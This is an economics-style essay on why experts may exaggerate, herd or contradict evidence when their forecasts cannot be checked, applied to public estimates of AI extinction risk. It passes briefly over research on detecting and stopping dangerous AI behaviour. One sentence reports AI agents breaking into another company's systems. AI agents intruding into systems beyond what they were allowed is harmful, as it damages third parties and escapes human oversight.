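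Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach the opposite conclusion about age. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Again, the market never observes whether she was right. At first she exaggerates her own information, because large adjustments suggest that she has learned a lot. Later she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments when new information arrives, because a big change would suggest that her earlier decisions rested on poor information.

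The two predictions are compatible because they concern different kinds of career. Avery and Chevalier's prediction applies to someone who moves from one problem to another and gradually learns how able she is. Prendergast and Stole's manager stays with a single question whose answer doesn't change, and everyone can see what she said about it before. Someone who has argued publicly about AI extinction for a decade looks more like Prendergast and Stole's manager. If the model fits, she will change her mind too little, and may end up far from her peers just because their views have changed. This stubbornness could be as strategic as exaggerating, but it isn't anti-herding, because she is protecting her own record and may not care what others say.

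A good reputation can also make an expert bolder without making her want to stand out. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, highly regarded decision makers herd less, partly because their standing gives them more confidence in their private signals and partly because it protects them if things go badly. A Turing laureate may therefore disagree with everyone simply because being wrong would do little damage to an established reputation.

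Experts who know their own ability do not always exaggerate, however. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that it depends on what the audience thinks an expert is reporting. If people expect her overall belief, she wants to exaggerate it, since more able experts have more extreme beliefs. If they expect only her own evidence, she still shades it towards the prior, though less so the more able she is. People who ask for someone's p(doom) usually want an overall belief, which gives the expert a reason to exaggerate.

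### When only the best forecast wins

So far the audience has tried to work out how able each expert is. In a forecasting contest, it simply gives the prize to whoever came closest. The *Wall Street Journal* ran such a contest among economists every six months and typically rewarded the winner with a write-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that contests like this matter because people have limited attention. People can remember who came first more easily than how far off each forecaster was.

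In their second model, a very large number of forecasters share a prior, have equally precise private signals and publish at the same time. Those who hit the true figure split a prize. A forecaster therefore wants a number that is likely to be right, but that few others will have chosen if it is right. Her expected winnings are the probability that her number is right, divided by the proportion of forecasters who choose it when it is right.

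The growth example shows why a forecaster here gains by departing from honesty. Suppose again that the prior and the private signals each have a typical error of one point, and that all the other forecasters are honest. The economist whose figures pointed to 3% considers 2.5% the most likely outcome. If she publishes 2.6% instead, her chance of being right falls by only about 1%, because her beliefs are nearly flat around their peak. But the number of rivals who would share the prize with her falls by about 5%, because they all give some weight to the prior of 2%, so fewer of them publish forecasts further from it. Her expected share of the prize therefore rises, and it keeps rising until she publishes 3%, which is her raw signal with no weight given to the prior.

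Her rivals can work this out too. As they all put more weight on their own signals, they spread out, and leaving the crowd becomes less rewarding. To find where this stops, suppose that every rival puts weight C on her signal, and measure her signal s and her forecast c as distances from the prior. Moving c slightly further out has a cost, in a lower chance of being right, of (τ + ν)c − τs. It has a gain, in fewer people to share with, of τc(1 − C)²/C². In equilibrium the two are equal and she uses the same weight as everyone else, so c = Cs. Substituting this and simplifying gives

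νC² + τC − τ = 0,

and the positive solution is

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν).

This weight, C, is always greater than the honest τ/(τ + ν) and less than 1. In the growth example it is about 0.62, so the economist publishes 2.62%. Because C is below 1, nobody in equilibrium makes a forecast more extreme than her own signal, so the contest could not explain a forecast of 3.5% from an economist whose private figures pointed to 3%. The exaggeration disappears without prior information, because rivals then have nothing to cluster around.

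The same arithmetic works for extinction risk if log-odds replace growth. Suppose an expert's peers put the risk at 10% (−2.2 in log-odds), while her own reading of the evidence, taken alone, suggests 0.2% (−6.2). Suppose also that the consensus is three times as precise as her reading, so the honest weight on her reading is 0.25.

| Weight on her signal | Log-odds | Published estimate | Who would publish it |
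|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% | Someone who copies her peers |
| 0.06 | −2.5 | 7.9% | Someone who shades an honest estimate to look well informed |
| 0.25 | −3.2 | 3.9% | An honest expert |
| 0.43 | −3.9 | 1.9% | A contestant in equilibrium |
| 0.5 | −4.2 | 1.5% | Someone who exaggerates a little more than that |
| 1 | −6.2 | 0.2% | Someone who ignores her peers |

An expert with a belief of 3.9% could thus publicly state 7.9% or 1.9%, depending on which incentive she faces. Readers could work back from 1.9% to her honest 3.9% if they knew that she was in a contest and how reliable each source was, but in practice they know neither.

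With these numbers, an expert whose rivals were all honest would have no best forecast, because each further step away from 10% would raise her expected winnings. The number of rivals making similar forecasts would fall faster than her chance of being right. The same happens whenever the honest weight is below about 0.38, so in a field where private evidence is weak and everyone else is honest, the first person to exaggerate always gains by exaggerating more. In equilibrium there is a limit to how far she gains by exaggerating, but only because her rivals exaggerate too.

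One difficulty in applying this model is that nobody will ever publish the true log-odds of extinction the way a statistics office publishes growth figures. The only observable outcome is whether extinction happens. But a single prize also distorts probability forecasts. Krause et al. (2021) start from proper scoring rules, under which forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. These rules work when each forecaster is rewarded for her own score. If only the best score wins, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs.

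For example, if a contest has one yes-or-no question and the event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast scores best. An expert who reports her true estimate of 3.9% then beats peers who said 10% but loses to someone who said 1%, who in turn loses to someone who said 0.01%. Cutting her estimate almost to zero would hurt her score only if the event occurred, which she thinks is unlikely. Krause and co-authors designed a competition that removes this incentive, in which the most accurate forecaster has the best chance of winning but isn't certain to win.

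### How much competition it takes

Competition for reputation alone may not be enough to make experts exaggerate. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider experts who care how their talent compares with that of others. If their private signals are independent given the truth, competition gives them no extra reason to differ, and each behaves as she would if she were the only expert. A forecasting contest drives them apart because its rule, fixed in advance, rewards the closest forecast and ignores everything else the audience could learn. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez add that Ottaviani and Sørensen's result without a contest assumes equally regarded experts and an audience that always learns the truth. In their own model, differentiation returns when the experts' standing is unequal and feedback is rare.

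The number of winners also matters. *Herding and Divergent Behaviors in Competition* compares betting games in which all but the worst guessers win with games in which only a few do. When nearly everyone wins, a player mainly needs to avoid being the odd one out, so following the crowd is safe, but when few win, she has to depart from it. Participants in the experiment bet roughly as the model predicts. Public debate could resemble either game. An adviser on a government panel may keep her position as long as she isn't conspicuously wrong, while a guest on a television programme competes for one of very few places.

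Most experts probably face both pressures. Marinovic and colleagues combine them in a model where forecasters care partly about looking well informed and partly about winning a contest. Forecasts lie too close to the prior if the first motive dominates, and too far from it if the second does. The distortions cancel and everyone publishes her honest belief only at one exact balance between the two motives, which they call a knife-edge case. So an honest-looking number does not prove that a forecaster had no strategic motives.

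If forecasters care enough about looking well informed, they can no longer convey their exact evidence in the combined model, just as in the first one. Some competition therefore makes them more informative, because it gives them a reason to disclose unusual evidence that they would otherwise hide.

### Whether exaggeration makes the crowd wiser

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, analysed a contest in which each forecaster has one signal that everybody shares and one of her own, and the closest forecast wins. Strategic exaggeration makes each forecaster less accurate, but their average is more accurate than it would have been if they had all been honest.

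This is because honest forecasters, as a group, give too much weight to what they all know. Each sensibly hedges towards the prior because her own evidence might be wrong. In a large crowd, independent errors in the private evidence cancel out, but the hedging stays in the average even though it is no longer needed. If growth turns out to be 3% in the earlier example, a large crowd of honest economists will have forecast 2.5% on average, although their private figures averaged 3%. A crowd of contestants will have forecast 2.62% on average. Across all possible growth rates, each contestant's expected squared error is about 6% higher than an honest forecaster's, but the expected squared error of the crowd's average is about 42% lower.

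The advantage does not require independent evidence. When forecasters' private signals become similar enough, they start to randomize their forecasts to avoid all making the same one, but Lichtendahl and colleagues find that the competitive crowd remains more accurate. Similar signals do limit how good either average can be. Researchers who have all read the same papers and tested the same AI models may share a mistake, which averaging cannot remove.

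The result also depends on what kind of disagreement people are rewarded for. A contestant exaggerates in the direction of her own evidence, so her forecast still adds that evidence to the average. An expert who contradicts the previous speaker regardless of her own evidence adds none, and her statement cancels the previous speaker's. The contestant can improve public opinion even though she misstates her beliefs, but only if people average her forecast with many others, because someone who listens to her alone would do better with an honest forecaster.

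## What changes when a prediction cannot be checked?

Many models of reputation assume that the audience learns the truth and then judges the experts, as clients can judge forecasters once the official growth figure is out. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez point out that other models assume the truth never comes out. This second assumption fits human extinction much better.

### Why survival is weak evidence

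Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one expert thinks AI has a steady 10% chance of killing everyone in each decade, and another puts it at 0.01%. The first expert's forecast still gives humanity a 97% chance of surviving the next three years. A listener who found the two equally credible at the start should therefore favour the second expert by only about 51 to 49 after three years of survival. It would take about 220 years of survival to reach odds of ten to one.

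Very high estimates with near deadlines are an exception, since anyone who is almost certain of extinction within five years will look badly wrong if humanity survives. But many estimates have no deadline. The AI researchers whose answers Kauk used gave estimates from 0% to 100%, and because the question they answered set no date, survival so far does not refute even an estimate of 100%.

A forecaster's good record on other subjects doesn't help much either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* imagines two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she greatly overstates very rare dangers. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the better score.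 The same rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% on something that then happens, so the essay concludes that an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range. That is good advice for rare events in general, but nobody would be left to apply the penalty after an extinction.

Nobody can test the extinction hypothesis by experiment, either. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, write that it is one "we should not test empirically" unless we are already confident it is false. They add that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

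The feedback that does exist also favours forecasts of survival. An expert who cares only about her reputation can ignore outcomes in which nobody survives to judge her, and in all other outcomes the forecast of survival is right. This gives every expert a reason to be reassuring, whatever her peers say, so it is not a reason to differ from them. The incentive is also weaker for disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation.

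### Two experts of unequal standing

In the 2025 version of their paper, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez model two experts who speak at the same time about a question with two possible answers, which are equally likely beforehand. Each expert is either wise, with a private signal that is always right, or ordinary, with a signal that is right with a probability γ between one half and one. She knows which she is, but the audience knows only her reputation, the probability that she is wise. One expert starts with a higher reputation than the other. After they speak, the audience learns the true answer with probability μ and revises both reputations. This chance of feedback, μ, can take any value above zero.

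Ordinary experts in this model care about relative standing. If the experts' revised reputations are a₁ and a₂, the first expert's payoff is her share of the total, a₁/(a₁ + a₂). This fits settings where experts compete for a listener's limited time. Wise experts care only about their own reputation, an assumption based on psychological research suggesting that people who doubt themselves compare themselves with others more. Wise experts can therefore always be honest without lowering their payoff, so the interesting results concern the ordinary ones.

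According to Proposition 2, ordinary experts who care only about their own reputation also report their signals honestly, no matter how unequal the two experts' reputations are or how small the chance of feedback. Proposition 3 gives the same result for experts who do care about their share but start with equal reputations.

Dishonesty appears in Proposition 4, where experts have unequal reputations and care about their relative standing. Everyone is honest if the chance of feedback is above a certain threshold. Below it, the stronger expert, if she is ordinary, sometimes says the opposite of what her signal indicates. She always does so below a second, lower threshold, which is above zero only if her reputation exceeds her rival's by enough. The weaker expert is always honest.

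When two experts contradict each other and nobody knows the answer, the audience mostly blames the one it trusted less. The more trusted expert therefore gains by disagreeing, because the disagreement hurts her rival more than it hurts her. The less trusted expert cannot gain this way.

This differs from the anti-herding and contest models, in which experts exaggerate what their own evidence shows. Here there is no accepted opinion to contradict, and the stronger expert ignores her evidence.

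### A worked example

Suppose the stronger expert has a reputation of 0.9 and the weaker one 0.5, an ordinary expert's signal is right 60% of the time, and the audience expects both experts to be honest. The audience then thinks the stronger expert will be right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the weaker one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

If the two experts disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the stronger expert is right and the weaker one is wrong is 0.96 × 0.20, or 0.192, and the chance of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80, or 0.032. Without feedback, the audience therefore favors the stronger expert at odds of six to one.

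| | Stronger expert's reputation | Weaker expert's reputation | Stronger expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they speak | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| They agree, no feedback | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| They disagree, no feedback | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Agreement improves both experts' reputations, but it helps the weaker expert more, so the stronger expert's share falls. Disagreement somewhat damages the stronger expert's reputation and nearly destroys her rival's.

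She has to speak without hearing her rival, so to disagree she must guess what the other will say, and her own signal is her best clue. If she is ordinary, her signal matches the weaker expert's statement 56% of the time, so contradicting her signal raises the chance of a disagreement from 44% to 56%. This increases her average share from 0.56 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.90 = 0.732 to 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.90 = 0.768.

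This reverses when feedback is certain. An expert who turns out to be wrong loses her whole reputation, because wise experts never err. If she is right, her share is 0.60 when her rival is also right and 1 when her rival is wrong, which averages 0.68. Following her signal makes her right 60% of the time, for an expected share of 0.408, while contradicting it makes her right 40% of the time, for an expected share of 0.272. The two strategies do equally well when the chance of feedback is about 0.21. Below that, she does better by contradicting her signal.

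With the same numbers, a stronger expert who cared only about her own reputation would be honest even without feedback, because she would expect 0.873 from following her signal and 0.858 from contradicting it. If the experts began as equals, each would have half the total whether they agreed or not, so even the slightest chance of feedback would keep them honest.

This happens even when the audience understands the stronger expert's motives. The paper's formulas imply that she contradicts her signal every time once the chance of feedback is below about 0.18, even though the audience knows that ordinary experts in her position do so. With no feedback and an audience that expects this, she would get 0.746 from contradicting her signal and 0.716 from following it. She therefore doesn't need a gullible audience, unlike the expert in the earlier example who dissented whatever her evidence showed.

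The temptation to be dishonest grows with the gap in reputation between the two experts. If the stronger expert's reputation were 0.6, honesty would fail only when the chance of feedback was below 6%. If it were 0.99, honesty would fail below about 25%. Better evidence can also strengthen this temptation. If ordinary signals were right 85% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold in the main example would rise from 21% to 26%, because the stronger expert could predict her rival's statement more reliably.

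Other payoffs, including the simple difference between the two reputations, produce the same behaviour if feedback is rare enough and the stronger expert's reputation is high enough. But the size of her lead has to matter to her. A prize for whoever ends with the higher reputation does not produce the behaviour, because the stronger expert would win it anyway.

So far there is little evidence that people behave like this. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez offer two historical anecdotes, one of them about the Count of Floridablanca, a powerful Spanish minister who dismissed a subordinate's warnings about unrest in the American colonies about forty years before the independence movements began. They admit that it is "somewhat difficult and daring" to claim that their model explains any particular case. Alventosa, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, in *An Experiment on Reputation*, describe a laboratory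 test in which sellers with unequal reputations advise buyers about a product. They hypothesize that sellers with stronger reputations will contradict those with weaker ones.

*Looking into crystal balls* (Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) describes an experiment on reputation in general. Participants often misreported their information even when honesty could be an equilibrium, and evaluators struggled to work out what the reporters were doing. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by the accuracy of their predictions, but nobody can do this for predictions about extinction.

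### How much feedback do nearer events provide?

In the model, the audience either learns the truth or gets no feedback, whereas people who follow AI regularly see ambiguous clues. To add such clues to the example, suppose the audience always sees one public clue that points to the right answer with a known probability, and otherwise never learns the truth. The clue would have to be right about 84% of the time before the ordinary stronger expert did better by being honest.

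There are clues that strong about the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the 2022 participants did on AI questions that have since been settled. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four results would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because one underlying surprise about language models probably explains most of them. Still, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were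 further off.

None of this settled who was right about extinction. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. Fast progress is also weak evidence about extinction, because a very capable AI might be safe. An expert who expected slow progress has lost some credibility, but she can revise her timetable without changing her p(doom). Likewise, people can check LeCun's predictions about what language models cannot do, but he can revise those without changing his p(doom).

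Accidents and safety tests provide more relevant evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes studying the preconditions for a catastrophe, such as how long AI systems can operate on their own and whether people notice dangerous behaviour in time and can stop it. It concedes that estimating a probability of extinction from those results still takes further assumptions. An audience can also learn little about two experts from an incident unless it knows how strongly each of them expected it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei and LeCun drew opposite lessons, and a listener with no earlier forecasts to compare could see the incident as supporting either man.

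Some evidence suggests that forecasters behave differently when nobody will check their predictions soon. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" recedes. That would be a bias in sincere beliefs rather than strategic dissent. People who think AI is fairly safe now but will become dangerous later would also be expected to produce this pattern.

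Researchers have tried to create artificial feedback for predictions that cannot be checked. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which teams of forecasters with good records predict another such team's median forecast and learn within days how well they did. The method assumes that careful forecasters will converge on the truth. *AI as Normal Technology* doubts this for AI, where extra effort may turn up no useful evidence, and notes that forecasters could simply copy the medians from the last tournament. Someone with a sincere but unusual view would also gain nothing by forecasting from it, because the score rewards knowing what others think.

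### How well does the model fit the AI debate?

The debate fits the model's main assumptions, since feedback is rare, reputations are unequal and experts compete for attention. But the model predicts dissent only between experts of unequal standing. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a prize, and to the extent that the public sees them as equals, none of them gains by contradicting the others. A famous scientist has more to gain from contradicting a young safety researcher.

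The result also depends heavily on having only two experts. Suppose three more experts, each as reliable as the weaker one, gave their opinions independently. Their majority would be right about 90% of the time, above the 84% accuracy that a public clue needs to restore honesty. A stronger expert who contradicted her signal would then often be alone in disagreeing with a credible majority. This protection against dishonesty is weaker in AI, where experts' mistakes are probably not independent.

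Other omissions make the model hard to apply at all. Its experts choose between two answers, while a p(doom) can be any probability, and someone who says 3% hasn't plainly contradicted someone who says 10%. Its wise experts have a signal that is always right, which nobody in the real debate has, although dishonesty survives, and can become more common, when the model is changed so that wise experts sometimes err. The only reward in the model is reputation, so it excludes share prices, regulation and the sale of rival technologies. The model also assumes that the chance of feedback is the same whichever answer is true, which is false of extinction.

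The model's least realistic assumption may be that everyone starts at even odds and agrees on which expert is stronger. People who already fear AI probably trust Hinton more than LeCun, and people who don't may trust LeCun more. Each man's supporters could then consider him the stronger expert, a case the model doesn't cover.

The model shows that a respected expert could gain by contradicting her evidence when nobody can check her prediction, but it cannot identify anyone who has done so. Even in the worked example, most dissent is sincere. When the chance of feedback is below 0.18 and every ordinary expert in the stronger position contradicts her signal, the two experts disagree 23.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% if everyone were honest. In about a quarter of those disagreements, the stronger expert is misreporting her signal. In the rest, she is wise and says what she knows, and the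 weaker expert is mistaken.

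## Do forecasters in other fields exaggerate their differences?

Economists have looked for exaggeration mainly among stock analysts and macroeconomic forecasters, who publish thousands of numbers and usually find out within a year or two whether they were right. Most tests of their numerical forecasts find that they exaggerate their differences from other forecasters, though some studies find herding instead. Showing why forecasters exaggerate is much harder than showing that they do.

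How closely forecasts cluster is a poor guide to whether forecasters exaggerate their differences. Marinovic and colleagues examined the forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004, and growth varied about a third more than the forecasts did. Honest forecasts always vary less than outcomes, as Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, because a forecaster with imperfect evidence hedges towards the prior. Journalists often mistake this caution for herding. Analysts may also agree simply because they have read the same company reports.

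### The overshooting test

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test for herding and exaggeration that doesn't require knowing what forecasters believe. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is €2.00 a share and an analyst publishes €2.40. If that is her honest best estimate, she must think the true figure is as likely to be below it as above it, so over many such forecasts she should overshoot the outcome half the time. She will overshoot less often than that if she believes €2.60 and has herded to €2.40, and more often if she believes €2.20 and has exaggerated. For forecasts below the consensus, overshooting means coming in below the outcome.

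The test calculates the share of forecasts that overshoot on each side of the consensus, then averages the two shares. Four growth forecasts by one economist can illustrate the arithmetic.

| Year | Consensus | Her forecast | Outcome | Did she overshoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.0% | 2.6% | Yes |
| 2 | 2% | 2.8% | 3.1% | No |
| 3 | 2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | 1.2% | 2.3% | Yes |

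She overshot in one of the two years when she was above the consensus and in both years when she was below it, so her score is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. An honest forecaster would score at least 75% by luck in 5 out of 16 such sets of four forecasts, so the test needs a great many forecasts to distinguish exaggeration from luck.

Averaging the two sides protects the test against general optimism and surprises that affect everybody. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from 1998, when 83% of German analysts' earnings forecasts turned out too high. Forecasts above the consensus were too high 86% of the time, which on its own would suggest strong exaggeration, but those below it were too low only 18.5% of the time. The average was 52.3%, close to the 50% expected of honest forecasts.

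Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American stock analysts and found that the analysts anti-herd, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues repeated the test on 77,279 analysts' forecasts about 378 German companies between 1994 and 2005. The score was 58.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.9% to 58.6%, and it was above 50% every year. They also describe an earlier study by Eric Zitzewitz, who used a different method on American analysts' forecasts from 1993 to 1999 and estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the overshooting test to forecasts of how many new homes builders will start and also found anti-herding.

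In the growth example used earlier, where an economist trusts her prior and her private evidence equally, she would score about 57% if she followed the winner-take-all contest strategy and about 35% if she shaded her forecast to look well informed. The German analysts scored 58.3%, so they behaved roughly like contestants, if their private evidence was about as good as the public evidence.

If analysts exaggerated to stand out, they should have exaggerated more when they had more rivals. German analysts did, scoring 56.4% on companies followed by 20 analysts or fewer and 61.0% on those followed by more than 45. But the American study found the opposite relationship, so the number of analysts doesn't reliably predict exaggeration. The German analysts also exaggerated about companies on the Neuer Markt, the exchange for young technology firms, during the dot-com bubble, although popular opinion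 blamed analysts' herding for worsening the crisis.

The test detects exaggeration but not its motive, because an analyst who sincerely overrates her own research will overshoot as often as one who exaggerates for effect.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Marinovic and colleagues tried to estimate the motives directly. They fitted their model, in which forecasters care about both looking well informed and winning a contest, to 1,318 of the *Business Week* forecasts. Private evidence about growth was poor, so an honest forecaster should have given it a weight of only 0.13, but the forecasters gave it 0.27. If the prior was 3% and a forecaster's own evidence pointed to 5%, she should have published 3.27% and instead published 3.54%. This doubled her difference from the prior, but few readers would have called her a contrarian.

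The estimated concern for looking well informed was too small to distinguish from zero, and the paper concludes that competition dominates. That concern still mattered a little. Under the contest formula given earlier, forecasters who cared only about winning would have used a weight of about 0.32.

The model assumes that all the forecasters share a prior. If some start from different views of the economy, their forecasts will differ more for honest reasons, and the estimate of exaggeration will be too high. Marinovic and colleagues accept this, and add that overconfidence would also fit their results.

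One of their comparisons casts doubt on reputation as the cause. Forecasters who exaggerate to win recognition should stop when their names aren't published. But forecasts in a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that doesn't publish names were even more dispersed than those in the survey that does. This isn't decisive, because forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for the public. Still, it means nobody has shown that economists' public forecasts differ from their private ones.

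The best evidence for a reputational motive comes from differences in how forecasters are paid. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) assumes that forecasters have regular clients, who monitor accuracy closely, and occasional clients, who go to whoever did best last time. The model predicts that even if every economist believes the same thing, some will publish unusual forecasts to try to win the occasional clients, and those whose pay depends most on publicity will publish the most unusual ones.

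Laster and colleagues checked this against twenty years of forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys forecasters. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters often departed from it substantially. How far they departed depended on their employer's industry, as the model predicts. If they had wanted only accuracy, they would probably have stayed closer to the consensus. But industries differ in more than pay. A firm whose main business is selling forecasts may hire people with unusual theories, who would then publish unusual numbers in good faith.

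### Evidence of herding

Stock recommendations seem to follow a different pattern from earnings forecasts. In *Do Analysts Herd?* (2010), Jegadeesh and Kim found that share prices react more when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They infer that investors know analysts herd and discount moves towards the consensus. The study covered 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Clients can check earnings forecasts more easily than recommendations, because a company eventually announces its earnings, while people can argue for years about whether "buy" was good advice. If this difference explains the herding, weak feedback may encourage conformity, though a comparison of two products can't establish this.

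Studies of earnings forecasts don't all find exaggeration either. *Do financial analysts herd?* notes that each additional forecaster should make forecasts more spread out if forecasters want to differ, and less spread out if they want to agree. Its natural experiment gave strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports randomized experiments on Estimize, a website where professionals and students post earnings forecasts. Users who saw other people's forecasts leaned towards them.

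An analyst who moves toward a colleague's forecast may be treating it as evidence rather than herding. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, estimated that when an analyst's new forecast is one cent above a colleague's, the colleague raises hers by between 0.21 and 0.36 cents. More reputable analysts have more influence. After allowing for news that reaches everyone at once, Cohn and Juergens found no evidence that career worries make analysts herd or anti-herd.

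In studies of currency forecasts, the answer can depend heavily on the method. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt used monthly forecasts of nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. When they measured whether forecasters revise towards the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. The share fell to 44% when they used the previous consensus, which forecasters could actually have seen. Tests based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and mostly anti-herding in the rest. The overshooting test also leaned towards anti-herding, especially for longer-range forecasts.

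In the most extensive recent study of the subject, Allayioti and Garratt conclude that forecasters differ mainly because they hold different views and make random errors. They also find that uncertainty, measured in many ways, has little effect on whether forecasters bias their forecasts toward the consensus or away from it.

### Who can afford to be bold

Inexperienced analysts have good reason not to stand out. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that they are more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts that are no less accurate. As one would expect, they stay closer to the consensus.

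*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* comes closer to isolating the effect of reputation by treating an award as a sudden boost to it. The study compares changes in the behaviour of stock analysts who won an award with changes among runners-up of similar ability, since comparing famous analysts with obscure ones would confuse reputation with talent. The results broadly support the prediction that a higher reputation makes people herd less. However, an analyst who stops herding becomes more honest and does not necessarily start to exaggerate.

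Experienced forecasters may exaggerate their differences. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2002 study by the economist Owen Lamont, who found that older and more established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate predictions. This suggests exaggeration, because their accuracy should have improved if they had merely felt freer to use good private evidence. Clement and Tse, whom they also cite, found that experienced stock analysts are bolder too, but that bold forecasts are more accurate than those close to the consensus, which suggests that the boldness reflects good evidence. Among the German analysts, experience made no difference.

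Some career rewards favour one side of a question rather than disagreement itself. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs, even after controlling for accuracy. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell. Because this commercial bias pushes every forecast in the same direction, the overshooting test largely filters it out.

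### What people gain by standing out

Investors pay more attention to recommendations that contradict the consensus, according to Emory Business, so a contrarian analyst gets a bigger audience even when most analysts stay close to it. She can also become famous by making one extreme prediction that comes true. But Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement.

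An example with two economists shows why. Suppose again that the prior for growth is 2%, and that the prior and each economist's private figure have a typical error of one point. One economist honestly averages the two, while the other ignores the prior and publishes her private figure. Growth then turns out to be an unusual 4%. The honest economist had a 16% chance of forecasting within half a point of that, and the other had a 38% chance. If only one of them came that close, it was probably the one who exaggerates. Clients who hire whoever predicted the boom will therefore tend to hire the worse forecaster, whose average squared error over all years is twice as large.

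In the best-known study of political experts, Philip Tetlock tracked their predictions over about two decades. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also reported that the more famous experts were, the less accurate they tended to be. This may be because journalists prefer confident people who tell a simple story, or because fame makes people overconfident. In either case, the experts could believe everything they say.

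Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk, because the argument concerns a distant danger and the dissenters are far outnumbered. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians*, compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles. In mainstream outlets the two groups received almost equal coverage, even though the contrarians are a small minority with less scientific authority. But the study included only contrarians who were already prominent, so it can't show that a typical scientist would become better known by denying climate change.

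People can also stand out by their choice of subject or by speaking first. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) cites two studies of people who publish stock analysis on social media. About one sixth of brokers' reports between 2006 and 2017 came after social media analysis, and the social media analysts concentrated on different companies from the ones brokers cover. Analysts can stand out in these ways without exaggerating, since someone who writes about a neglected company can be entirely honest.

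In Smirnov and Starkov's model, analysts know whether they are competent. Making a prediction slightly lowers an analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, so an incompetent analyst does better by staying quiet unless the very top analysts receive disproportionately large rewards. Smirnov and Starkov call markets with such rewards superstar markets, and give consulting contracts as an example of the rewards.

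### Which of these conditions hold for famous AI figures?

Job security clearly differs among people who speak publicly about AI extinction risk. LeCun and Musk run their own companies, and neither is likely to lose his job for an unusual opinion about extinction. Coxon, by contrast, announced his fears as he resigned. Studies of analysts suggest that famous people will speak more boldly than junior ones, but they don't show whether famous people will be more honest or exaggerate more.

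Attention is also very unequal in AI, as in a superstar market, and Coxon's post shows how quickly a startling statement can reach an audience. However, neither LeCun nor Musk makes a living from forecasts. The economists in the Blue Chip survey could lose clients by being dull, whereas Musk was famous long before he gave a p(doom). Either man may enjoy the attention, but the evidence on pay is hard to apply to them.

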